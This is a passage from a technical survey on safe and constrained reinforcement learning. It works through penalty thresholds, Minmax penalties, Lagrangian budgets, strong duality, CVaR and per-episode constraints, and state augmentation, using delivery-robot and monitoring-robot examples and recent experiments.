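The theorem requires deterministic dynamics, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to noise if "safe" means that the agent can avoid a violation whatever the noise does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* similarly defines a safe action in a random environment as one whose every possible outcome stays within the largest set of states that the agent can remain in forever. If the noise can push the agent out of every such set, no policy is safe in this sense, and Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance.

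The time to failure must also have an upper limit. It always does in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, because a doomed agent can't return to a state it has already visited. If it could, it could repeat that loop forever and would not be doomed. In smooth physical models the limit often doesn't exist. For example, when a motor holds up a leaning pole, there is an angle at which the motor's full strength exactly balances gravity. A pole just past that angle will fall, but the fall can take arbitrarily long if the pole starts close enough to it. With no limit on T, the formula gives no finite threshold. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are usually wrong about very slow failures, and that real systems fail within some bounded time.

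The agent must also start in a state from which it can still avoid breaking the rule. No penalty can prevent a collision when the car is already 5 metres from the pedestrian. Discounting makes a later penalty count for less, so with a large penalty the best policy from there is to delay the collision as long as possible, whether or not this makes it gentler.

Finally, the optimisation has to be exact. With a penalty of 1.7, just above the threshold, the delivery robot's permitted route is worth 6.98 and its shortcut 6.96, so an estimate that is off by 0.03 can reverse their order. A penalty of 5 widens the gap to 3.16, which is a good reason to go well above the threshold. But very large penalties can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They leave open whether any finite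 penalty is enough when a neural network represents the values. The network shares its parameters across states, so a huge loss in a doomed state can change its estimates for nearby safe states.

The result also covers only rules that allow no risk. If the designer permits a small risk, a penalty may fail to single out a suitable policy.

### The Minmax penalty for random environments

When actions have uncertain results, avoiding every violation may be impossible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible from every starting point. This minimum can be far from zero. In their setting there is no discounting, and the task ends when the agent reaches either a safe goal or an unsafe state. They propose the following reward for entering an unsafe state, which they call the Minmax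 penalty:

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. The diameter D is the largest expected number of moves any policy can take before the task ends. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

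The diameter limits how much task reward an agent can gain by being reckless. The required penalty also depends on the controllability, because a reckless policy doesn't always break the rule and a careful one sometimes does. If recklessness raises the chance of a violation by only 10 percentage points, it adds only a tenth of a violation on average, so the penalty has to be ten times as large to outweigh the same gain.

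According to Theorem 1 of the paper, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below the Minmax penalty, and every optimal policy is unsafe if the reward is above it. Together, these claims would make the Minmax penalty formula an exact threshold. The paper's example is small enough to check by hand.

In the chain-walk example, an agent has to pass through a middle state to reach a goal. At the start, a cautious action leads to the middle state with probability 1 − p and to an unsafe state with probability p. A risky action reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, each move reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Every move has a reward of −1, except entering the unsafe state, which has a reward of R.

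At p = 0, nothing is random. The cautious action takes two moves and earns −2, while the risky one earns R, so the agent is cautious only if R is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, with D = 2, C = 1 and R_max = 0 (the reward for remaining in a final state).

At p = 0.25, reaching the goal from the middle state takes 1.33 moves on average, so a successful trip costs 2.33. The returns are:

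cautious: 0.25 × R − 0.75 × 2.33 = 0.25R − 1.75

risky: 0.75 × R − 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.75R − 0.58

The cautious action is better when R is below −2.33. The diameter is still 2, but the controllability has fallen to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the formula gives −4. The first half of the theorem holds here, since any reward below −4 is also below −2.33. The second half fails at R = −3, for example, where the cautious action earns −2.5 and the risky one −2.83, so the optimal policy is safe although the theorem implies it is unsafe. As p approaches 0.5, the true threshold approaches −3, while the formula's value goes to minus infinity. A plot in the paper is consistent with this, since a smaller penalty without the diameter term still produced safe policies near p = 0.5.

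The definition of controllability also needs correcting. As written, C is 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two harmless routes to the same goal, and the formula is then undefined. Restricting the minimum to pairs of policies that differ in safety fixes this, and the argument for the first half still holds. The formula then gives a sufficient penalty, though sometimes one much larger than necessary.

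The later versions no longer rely on an exact formula. A 2024 workshop version of *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse and colleagues) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task's rewards are. It uses diameter and controllability only to bound this penalty from below and above, and reports that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for large problems. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the learning algorithm instead.

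### Learning the penalty from value estimates

As the agent learns, the algorithm records the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated for any state. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest recorded value minus the highest. In the 2023 version, the range between these two values always includes every reward seen so far.

After the delivery robot makes its first delivery, the highest recorded value is 10. If the lowest is 0, the penalty is 10, the same as the rough bound at the beginning of this section. Before that delivery, all the estimates may still be 0, which makes the penalty 0 too. An untrained robot is therefore less likely to freeze at the start, but its early violations go unpenalized.

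The algorithm leaves out the controllability term. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that in a random environment the penalty will grow anyway, because accidental violations push the lowest estimate down. The argument is plausible, but it does not prove that the penalty ends up large enough.

They tested it first in a small grid with a patch of lava next to the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each move subtracts 0.1, and a random action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.25. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they varied the probability of a random action from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties at higher probabilities. It still fell into the lava more often in those grids, since no policy can prevent every random action.

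The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards, in a version of the task modified so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Four methods were each run 10 times: a standard algorithm called TRPO, two constrained methods with a cost budget of 0, and TRPO with the learned penalty. Plain TRPO and the constrained methods earned high returns but often crashed. The robot trained with the learned penalty crashed far less often and earned somewhat less. In a simpler task with one large pillar, random disturbances made little difference to that robot's failure rate.

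These results support the algorithm as a practical way to choose a penalty. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning the penalty, because the main Safety Gym comparison doesn't include plain TRPO with a larger fixed penalty. The 2023 method applies only to tasks that end when a violation occurs. It also treats all violations as equally bad, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby.

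### When the policy must stay random

With entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus for random choices, no finite penalty is large enough to ensure that the optimal policy never breaks the rule. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the value of the action and α, the temperature, is the weight of the bonus. This is never zero, so even a terrible action keeps a small probability.

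Suppose the delivery robot has only one choice to make, between the permitted route and the shortcut at the start. The probability that it takes the shortcut is then:

| Penalty | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 46% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.000003% | 0.02% |

In their 2025 paper on entropy regularisation, Massiani and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in all deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. For any tolerance above zero, any large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each action that gives up safety below that tolerance, and brings the policy as close as desired to the best one that obeys the rule exactly. The sufficient penalty in their proof grows in proportion to the temperature, but only with the logarithm of the precision. For the delivery robot at temperature 1, each tenfold reduction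 in risk takes about 2.4 more points of penalty.

They also prove that above a finite penalty, the most likely action in every safe state is a safe one. This is useful because designers often train a random policy and then deploy a version that always takes the most likely action. With a penalty of 2 and a temperature of 1, the delivery robot's deployed policy never enters the restricted cell, while the random policy it comes from enters it in 42% of runs.

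Massiani and colleagues trained agents without noise, then disturbed their actions after deployment. One task was to lean a pendulum as far as possible towards an angle at which the motor could not hold it. With disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum torque, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided falling in 16% of episodes on average, while agents trained at 0.5 did so in nearly all of them. The agents trained at the higher temperature had learned to stay closer to upright, though they earned somewhat less reward. In a second task, a one-legged hopper also became steadier at higher temperatures, but some of the agents did so by standing still.

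## What does a penalty do when violations depend on chance?

So far, the violation has been entering the restricted cell. But many places are off limits only because something bad might happen there. Suppose that on each run, the cell holds a person with probability q, and the robot can't see whether anyone is there. The rule is now to avoid hitting that person. If the robot enters the cell when it is occupied, it hits the person, loses P and continues to its destination. If the cell is empty, the robot loses nothing by entering.

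The shortcut now loses 0.95 × q × P on average, so it is worth 8.57 − 0.95 × q × P, compared with 6.98 for the permitted route. To deter the agent from taking the shortcut, the penalty must exceed the old threshold divided by q, or about 1.67/q.

| Chance that a person is in the cell | Penalty needed to deter the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.01 | 167 |
| 0.001 | 1,674 |

A penalty of 100 keeps the robot out of the shortcut if a person is there one time in ten. If a person is there one time in a hundred, the expected loss of 0.95 is smaller than the 1.59 the robot gains by arriving early, so the optimal policy is to take the shortcut on every run. The robot then hits somebody about once in 100 runs.

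The risk the robot accepts depends on the job. With the same penalty of 100, it tolerates a risk of up to 1.7% for a parcel worth 10 and up to 3.3% for a parcel worth 20. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) include this among their objections to fixed penalties in *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general. The size of a penalty sets the trade-off between the task and the rule, but does not directly set the level of compliance. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a penalty that met this target without overshooting it took seven full training runs.

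### When every route carries some risk

Suppose the permitted route isn't perfectly safe either, and its second move hits somebody with probability 0.001. Keep q at 0.1 for the shortcut. The permitted route is now worth 6.98 − 0.00095 × P, and the optimal policy depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty | Optimal policy | Chance of hitting somebody per run |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 | Shortcut | 10% |
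| From about 17 to 7,350 | Permitted route | 0.1% |
| Above 7,350 | Staying put | 0 |

In the earlier example, an enormous penalty did no harm because the permitted route never incurred it. Here, a designer who sets the penalty at 10,000 to be safe gets a robot that never moves. The threshold theorems still hold, since staying put is the only policy that never breaks the rule, but people who buy a delivery robot want it to make deliveries.

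The usable range is wide in this example because one route is 100 times as risky as the other. If the permitted route had a risk of 0.05, only penalties from about 33 to 147 would make the agent choose it.

### Turning a budget into a penalty

The designer could instead state the acceptable risk directly, for example that at most 1% of runs may hit somebody. If the risk is 10% on the shortcut and 0.1% on the other route, the best policy within this limit takes the shortcut in one run out of eleven. Its expected return, excluding penalties, is 7.13.

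To look for such a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, one combines the return and the budget into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(policy, λ) = expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

Here d is the budget and λ is the multiplier, which is never negative. If the cost has the same discount factor as the reward, a multiplier of λ works exactly like a penalty of λ, because the term λ × d is the same for every policy. All collisions in the example happen on the second move, so a limit of 1% on their probability becomes a discounted budget of 0.0095.

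The designer doesn't have to guess λ. After each round of runs, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and corrects the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η controls how large the correction is. The penalty goes up when the policy exceeds its budget and down when it is under budget. Suppose η is 100, each round has enough runs to measure the cost accurately, and the robot always uses the best policy for the current λ.

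| Round | Multiplier | Route | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | 0.095 |
| 2 | 8.55 | Shortcut | 0.095 |
| 3 | 17.10 | Permitted | 0.00095 |
| 4 | 16.25 | Shortcut | 0.095 |
| 5 to 14 | Falls from 24.80 to 17.10 | Permitted | 0.00095 |
| 15 | 16.25 | Shortcut | 0.095 |

From round 4 on, the robot repeats a cycle of one round on the shortcut and ten on the permitted route. In the long run, 1% of its runs hit somebody, which is exactly what the budget allows. Yet it never uses a policy that solves the problem, because the shortcut hits somebody ten times as often as the budget allows and the permitted route less than half as often.

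### What strong duality guarantees

For any fixed λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the best return within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget loses nothing through the λ term. Strong duality holds if the lowest of these bounds equals that best return. For the robot, the lowest bound is 7.13, at a λ of about 16.9, and this equals the best return within the budget, so strong duality holds.

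Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved strong duality for constrained problems with bounded rewards, provided that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and without concavity the optimal values of a constrained problem and its dual usually differ.

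Their proof uses the way a policy divides its discounted time among state-action pairs. For any two policies, there is a third whose division of time is the average of theirs. Return and cost both add up over these pairs, so the third policy's return and cost are also the averages of theirs. A graph of the best return against the budget therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

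For the robot, this graph has three corners. It starts at staying put, with no cost and no return, climbs steeply to the permitted route, then rises more gently to the shortcut. The slopes of the two segments are 7,350 and 16.9, which are also the thresholds between the robot's three policies in the table of penalties. Any other fixed penalty selects a corner. If a budget falls between two corners, the right policy lies partway along the segment, and only a penalty equal to the segment's slope allows it. At that penalty, every point on the segment scores the same.

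This averaging requires policies that randomise. Suppose the permitted route had a risk of 9%, the limit were also 9%, and the robot could not randomise. The permitted route would then be the best choice within the limit, but no penalty would select it. The shortcut scores higher than the permitted route up to a penalty of about 90, and staying put scores higher beyond that. Ramirez and colleagues describe the same problem in deep learning, where a fixed penalty can miss the right solution if the trade-off curve is not convex. Paternain and colleagues show that policies represented by neural networks lose little, as long as the network can closely approximate any policy, including random ones.

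The proof also takes the environment's probabilities as fixed. A designer who knows only that q lies in some range may want the budget to hold even for the worst value. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) constructed such a problem with two states and two actions, where the lowest upper bound stays strictly above the best achievable return. They add that algorithms based on multipliers might still find the best policy in such problems, but strong duality no longer gives a reason to expect it.

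### The right penalty can leave the policy undecided

Even where strong duality holds, it gives the correct value and multiplier, but not the policy. Massiani and colleagues' *Safe Value Functions* illustrates this with an agent that has one safe state and one failure state. The agent can stay and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, and the budget for discounted risk is 0.01.

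If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its return is θ and its discounted risk is 0.1 × θ. The budget therefore allows a θ of at most 0.1, and since a higher θ earns more, 0.1 is the right answer. (This counts only the agent's first choice. If it faces the same choice again every time it stays, the right probability is about 0.091, and the rest of the example is unchanged.)

With a penalty of p for failure, the score is:

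θ − p × 0.1 × θ = θ × (1 − 0.1 × p)

Below a penalty of 10, the term in brackets is positive, so the best policy always fails. Above 10, the best policy never takes the risk and gives up reward that the budget would have allowed. At exactly 10, the score is 0 for every θ, so the right policy is optimal, but so are the policy that always fails and the one that never fails.

The ideal penalty doesn't depend on the budget either. If the designer raises the budget to 0.05, the right probability goes up to 0.5, and the ideal penalty is still 10. An engineer couldn't work out, even from the exact penalty, how much risk the designer meant to allow.

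*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find the best multiplier and then solve an ordinary problem. It compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, every strategy gives Alice the same expected winnings, so knowing Bob's best strategy doesn't tell her which one to use. But if she always plays rock, Bob can change his strategy and beat her. Alice needs the strategy that leaves Bob nothing to gain by changing his. Similarly, the policy must be one against which changing the multiplier gains nothing.

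The general reason is that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Adding a fixed penalty gives another ordinary Markov decision process, so the penalized problem has one too. If every solution to the constrained problem is randomized, then even at the ideal penalty, such a solution can at best tie with deterministic policies that don't solve the constrained problem.

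Constrained problems don't require much randomness. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a single risk budget, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state. Even this, according to the blog post, can be hard to defend in something like a self-driving car, where people will ask why the car acted as it did. But requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce return, and just checking whether any such policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard.

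A budget also makes the right behaviour in one place depend on how often the agent starts somewhere else. The post gives an example with two rooms in which only the first move matters. Crossing from the left room to the right one earns task reward but scores −1 on the rule, while starting in the right room scores +1. The average score must be at least 0, so starts on the right can offset crossings from the left. An agent that always starts on the left is not allowed to cross. If it starts there three times out of four, it can cross on a third of those starts, and if it starts there half the time, it can always cross.

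### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that moves among a central area and two regions it has to monitor. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. It can't stay in the centre, so from there it has to go to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the centre. Each monitoring requirement can be written as a budget for time away from that region, of at most two thirds of the total.

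The solution is easy to find by hand. Wherever the robot is, it picks each of its two options with probability one half, and it ends up spending a third of its time in each place.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each move spent in the centre, and rewards equal to the fixed weights λ₁ and λ₂ for each move spent in the two regions.

| Weights | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
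| Both below 1 | Spends half its time in the centre, the most it can |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stays in region 1 forever |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stays in region 2 forever |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, since all policies score the same |

With both weights below 1, the two regions share the remaining half of the robot's time, so at least one of them gets a quarter or less. In the cases not in the table, such as two equal weights above 1, a region also gets less time than required. The required policy is optimal only when both weights are exactly 1, but then the reward is the same everywhere, so the robot has nothing to learn from.

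### Giving the policy the multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the changing multipliers and make them part of the state. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and multipliers, and the policy learns what to do for each. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the multipliers determine the reward. After deployment, the robot starts with all multipliers at zero, acts for a while, and updates them with the rule above. It repeats this cycle of acting and updating for as long as it operates.

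In the monitoring problem, a region's multiplier rises while the robot neglects it. Once the multiplier passes 1 and exceeds the other region's, the robot goes to that region and stays until the multiplier falls again. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it is proportional to how far the robot's time in the region falls short of the requirement, so it works as a memory. In the simulation, the robot never spent exactly a third of its time in region 1 during any round of ten moves, but its average over all rounds was a third.

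Their theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each round's measurements are correct on average. Then, with probability one, the robot's long-run averages satisfy all the requirements. Its expected long-run reward is close to the best possible, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the step size η.

They tested the method on a larger version with four regions, which the robot had to monitor for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. In 100 runs of 200,000 steps each, the robot met all four requirements every time. This test had no other reward to maximise, so it supports only the part of the theorem about meeting requirements.

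The theorem applies to the whole sequence of actions taken while the multipliers keep changing. It doesn't guarantee a good policy for any particular setting of the multipliers, and in the monitoring problem most of those policies are terrible. An engineer who froze the multipliers at the end of training and deployed the resulting policy could easily end up with a robot that never leaves region 1. The guarantee also concerns averages over unlimited time, so it doesn't limit how bad a single run or week may be.

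The method can weaken further when its parts are approximate. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends it to teams of agents that communicate to agree on the multipliers. Some violation can remain in this setting, but it shrinks with more rounds of communication, smaller multiplier steps or a more expressive policy.

In principle, one can also average all the policies from the sequence into a single random policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical for neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour, and the alternative is to store every network. The 2020 blog post proposes updating the multiplier much faster than the policy. In its small simulation, this made the policy settle at the right mixture, while updating the multiplier slowly, which is more common,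 left the policy swinging between extremes. The post gives no full proof. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares several methods developed since then that have guarantees for the final policy.

An agent can also use memory instead of randomness. In an example from *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent earns 1 each time it chooses to continue and must keep its expected return at or below 1. The best policy without memory continues with probability 1/(1 + γ), which is 51% at γ = 0.95. Nearly half of its runs earn nothing, and about a quarter earn more than 1. A policy that remembers what it has done can continue exactly once and earn 1 every time. Both policies earn 1 on average, so they are equally good under a budget on the average.

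### Which rules a fixed penalty can express

A budget of zero avoids these difficulties. Massiani and colleagues explain that an agent allowed no risk faces an ordinary, unconstrained problem with the unsafe actions removed. That problem has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, and the same policy is optimal wherever the agent starts. Under the conditions of the threshold theorems, a large enough penalty has the same effect as removing those actions. The strong duality proof of Paternain and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires a policy whose violations are strictly below the budget, and no policy can have fewer than zero.

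A fixed penalty can single out the right policy for a non-zero budget only when the budget falls on a corner of the trade-off curve. If the designer allows the delivery robot a 0.1% chance of hitting somebody, every penalty between about 17 and 7,350 gives the right policy, but no penalty singles out the right policy for a 1% limit.

A designer can also penalise only the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. *CSPO* (2026) notes that whether a finite penalty of this kind is enough depends on its shape. For the robot, a penalty proportional to the excess works at any rate above 16.9, and the best policy then takes the shortcut in exactly one run out of eleven. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, a small enough overrun always gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. With a coefficient of 1,000, the optimal policy's risk is almost double the budget, and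 that risk falls to the budget only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

This kind of penalty can't be a fixed negative reward for each collision, because it depends on how often the policy causes collisions overall. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows more generally that rewards which depend only on the state and action cannot express a class of goals that includes constrained problems. The paper instead sets the learner against a second player that keeps changing the reward, much as the multiplier update changes the delivery robot's penalty from round to round.

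## Does a low average violation rate make each episode safe?

Agents with the same average violation rate can spread their violations across runs very differently. Suppose agent A commits one violation in every tenth run, agent B commits ten in every hundredth run, and neither commits any in its other runs. Both average 0.1 violations per run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
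| Runs with any violation | 10% | 1% |
| Runs with more than one violation | 0% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 10% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 10 |

If each violation has a penalty of 5, both agents lose 0.5 per run on average. If they also do the task equally well, they get the same average score, so the reward does not favour A over B.

### Four kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of a run, such as its number of violations, and let d be the budget.

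| Constraint | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average of C over all runs is at most d |
| Chance | The probability that C exceeds d is at most δ |
| Tail average | The average of C over the worst share α of runs is at most d |
| Almost sure | C is at most d with probability 1 |

The tail average is usually called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With a budget of 1, agent A satisfies all four constraints. Agent B satisfies the expected-cost constraint by the same margin but fails the almost-sure one. It also passes when CVaR is taken over the worst 10% of runs, because each terrible run is averaged with nine clean ones. Over the worst 1%, its average is 10 and it fails. Whenever the fraction of violating runs is smaller than α, the tail average equals the overall average divided by α. A designer worried about a disaster that happens once in a hundred runs therefore needs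 to set α to 1% or less.

A penalty for each violation addresses only the expected-cost constraint. If each violation carries a penalty P, a run with C violations loses P × C from its return. The average loss depends only on the average of C, not on how the violations are spread across runs. If the budget is zero, meeting the constraint also means that no run contains a violation.

A strict enough limit on the average also caps the probability of any violation in an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* to train a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl. Discounting weakens the cap. By their formula, if an episode lasts 500 moves and γ is 0.99, a budget meant to keep the risk of a violation below 1% guarantees only that it is below about 30%.

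They used a limit on the average because imposing the chance constraint directly tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem in which estimates that count the over-budget runs, or average the worst ones, fail when violations are rare. If 1% of runs break the rule, for example, 37% of batches of 100 runs contain no violations for the algorithm to learn from.

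In the squatting task, an ordinary penalty with a well-chosen weight was about as safe as the method of Mestres and colleagues and performed about as well. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they found no clear way to choose it in advance.

### Tails in trained agents

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst episodes of five standard constrained algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. The cost budget was 25 per episode, and they tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. The worst tenth of episodes had average costs of 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

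Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a better example of how a policy can meet the budget on average but exceed it in some episodes. On a task called PointGoal1, its average cost was 19, within the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

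### Adding the cost so far to the state

To keep each run within a budget, an agent has to know how much of the budget it has already used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example that has two actions. One earns reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent in the same state. The other ends the run. If the budget is 5, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times and then ends the run.

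A policy that depends only on the current position can't track how much damage it has done, so it can't reliably stop at the budget of 5. If it takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time and otherwise stops, its average damage is 5, which an expected-cost constraint would allow. But about a third of its runs exceed 5, and a sixth do no damage and earn nothing. The only such policy that never exceeds the budget is the one that always stops immediately.

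The remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. Castellano and colleagues then calculate a minimal budget for every action, which is the most damage that bad luck could still cause if the agent acted as carefully as possible afterwards. An agent is certain to stay within its budget if it only takes actions whose minimal budget is no larger than its remaining budget.

This calculation depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If somebody might be standing in the restricted cell, the delivery robot's shortcut has a minimal budget of 1, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. A robot with a budget of 0 can never take the shortcut. With a budget of 1 and many deliveries in a run, the robot may keep taking it until it hits somebody.

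*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the remaining budget to decide when a penalty applies. The budget starts at d and falls with every cost. The agent receives its ordinary reward until the budget goes negative, and −n on every move after that. Any standard algorithm can learn this modified task.

They prove that if the penalty n is infinite and some policy avoids an infinite loss, the optimal policy keeps every run within the budget with probability 1 and earns at least as much as any other policy that does. In practice n has to be finite. The optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but the designer can't tell from the theorem how large n must be.

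In the finite version, every move earns the same −n after the budget runs out, so the agent has no reason to avoid further violations. If it can end the run early, it gains by doing so.

In a test with a double pendulum, a multiplier method and CPO both met the budget on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, even though the simulated physics had no randomness. The policies of Sootla and colleagues performed best overall in this test. In a harder robot task, a few runs still exceeded the budget.

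Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly runs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more of them, probably for numerical reasons. Without the remaining budget in the state, the double-pendulum policy became overcautious and left much of its budget unused. The method doesn't limit violations during training.

### A penalty only for runs over budget

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty that keeps growing after a run exceeds its cost budget. The state includes the cost so far. A run that stays within the budget has no penalty, and a run that exceeds it loses λ times its whole cost. The agent receives the penalty for all earlier costs on the move that crosses the limit, then loses λ for each further unit of cost. The algorithm divides each penalty by the discount factor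 for its delay, so discounting does not reduce the penalty for late violations.

In their example, two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The budget is 4. If every run is penalized by λ per unit of cost, the third route becomes the best choice only when λ exceeds 2.5, because that route is penalized too. If the same penalty applies only to runs that exceed the budget, any λ above 1 is enough.

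However, penalizing only over-budget runs doesn't always prevent them when λ is smaller. Suppose a risky route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4 in nine runs out of ten, but a cost of 5, which is over budget, in the tenth. A harmless route has a reward of 9. At a λ of 0.5, the over-budget penalty lowers the risky route's average score only to 9.75, so the agent takes it, whereas an ordinary penalty would lower the score to 7.95 and the agent would choose the harmless route.

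An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), relates the size of the penalty to the risk. The optimal policy exceeds the budget d with probability at most α if

λ ≥ (best return with no constraint − best return of a policy that never exceeds the budget) / (α × d)

A policy that never exceeds the budget incurs no penalties, so the optimal policy under the penalized objective must score at least as high as the best such policy. Before penalties, it can't earn more than the best unconstrained policy. Its average penalty is therefore at most the difference between the best unconstrained return and the best within-budget return. Each over-budget run incurs a penalty of at least λ × d, so the fraction of runs that go over budget is at most that difference divided by λ × d.

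The formula fails for a budget of 0, but if costs are whole numbers, the same argument works with 1 in place of d. For the delivery robot with a 10% risk on the shortcut and a 0.1% risk on the permitted route, the difference in returns is 8.57, so the formula gives a λ of 857 for a limit of 1%. That is sufficient but about 50 times larger than necessary, since a penalty of 17 was already enough. The bound applies only to the optimal policy.

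Jiang and colleagues also consider applying the same penalty to every run that exceeds the budget. This is equivalent to a chance constraint at some risk level, but λ and the task determine that level, so the designer doesn't choose it directly. A third version penalizes only the excess over the budget. They call this a CVaR constraint, although it limits the excess averaged across all runs instead of the average cost of the worst runs.

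These methods don't always limit violations in the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested four approaches on PointGoal1, including one that adds the remaining violation budget to the state. As they strengthened the constraints, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 violations. In tasks with a speed limit for simulated walkers, several methods kept the worst tenth within 25 violations without reducing return.

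Their explanation is that tail control works only when episodes that are both safe and successful are common. That fits their data, but all the successes were in walking and running tasks and all the failures were in navigation, so other differences between the tasks could be responsible. Other work has had some success in navigation. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that, in a driving task with hazards, an agent penalized only for cost above the budget had an average excess of almost zero, with a relatively small loss of return.

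### The Craftax experiment

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) compared penalties with a per-episode constraint in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources, fights and builds tools. In each of three dilemmas, breaking a rule could raise the score:

- No Killing forbids killing passive creatures such as cows, which are easy food. The agent can grow plants instead.
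- Sustainability allows 8 units of wood per episode and counts each further unit as a violation.
- Proportional Force forbids killing a hostile creature that was more than 5 tiles away.

A detector gave a penalty of −10 for each violating move. The simplest method added this penalty to the game reward and ended the episode at the first violation, ended it at the fourth, or let it continue. A second method multiplied the penalty by a fixed weight between 0.1 and 10. A third, the multiplier method, adjusted the penalty during training to hold the average number of violations at a budget between 0.5 and 4.

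The per-episode method scores each episode by its own totals. With R for the game return, v for the number of violations and k for the number allowed, the score in the budgeted version is

R × gate − v

where the gate is nearly 1 as long as v is at most k, and nearly 0 beyond that. After each move, the agent receives the change in this score. Suppose k is 1 and the agent has a return of 20 and one kill, for a score of about 19. A second kill lowers the score to about −2, so that move earns −21. Any return the agent collects afterwards counts for almost nothing, and each further kill costs another point. To anticipate this, the agent needs to see its accumulated return and penalties, so these are part of its input.

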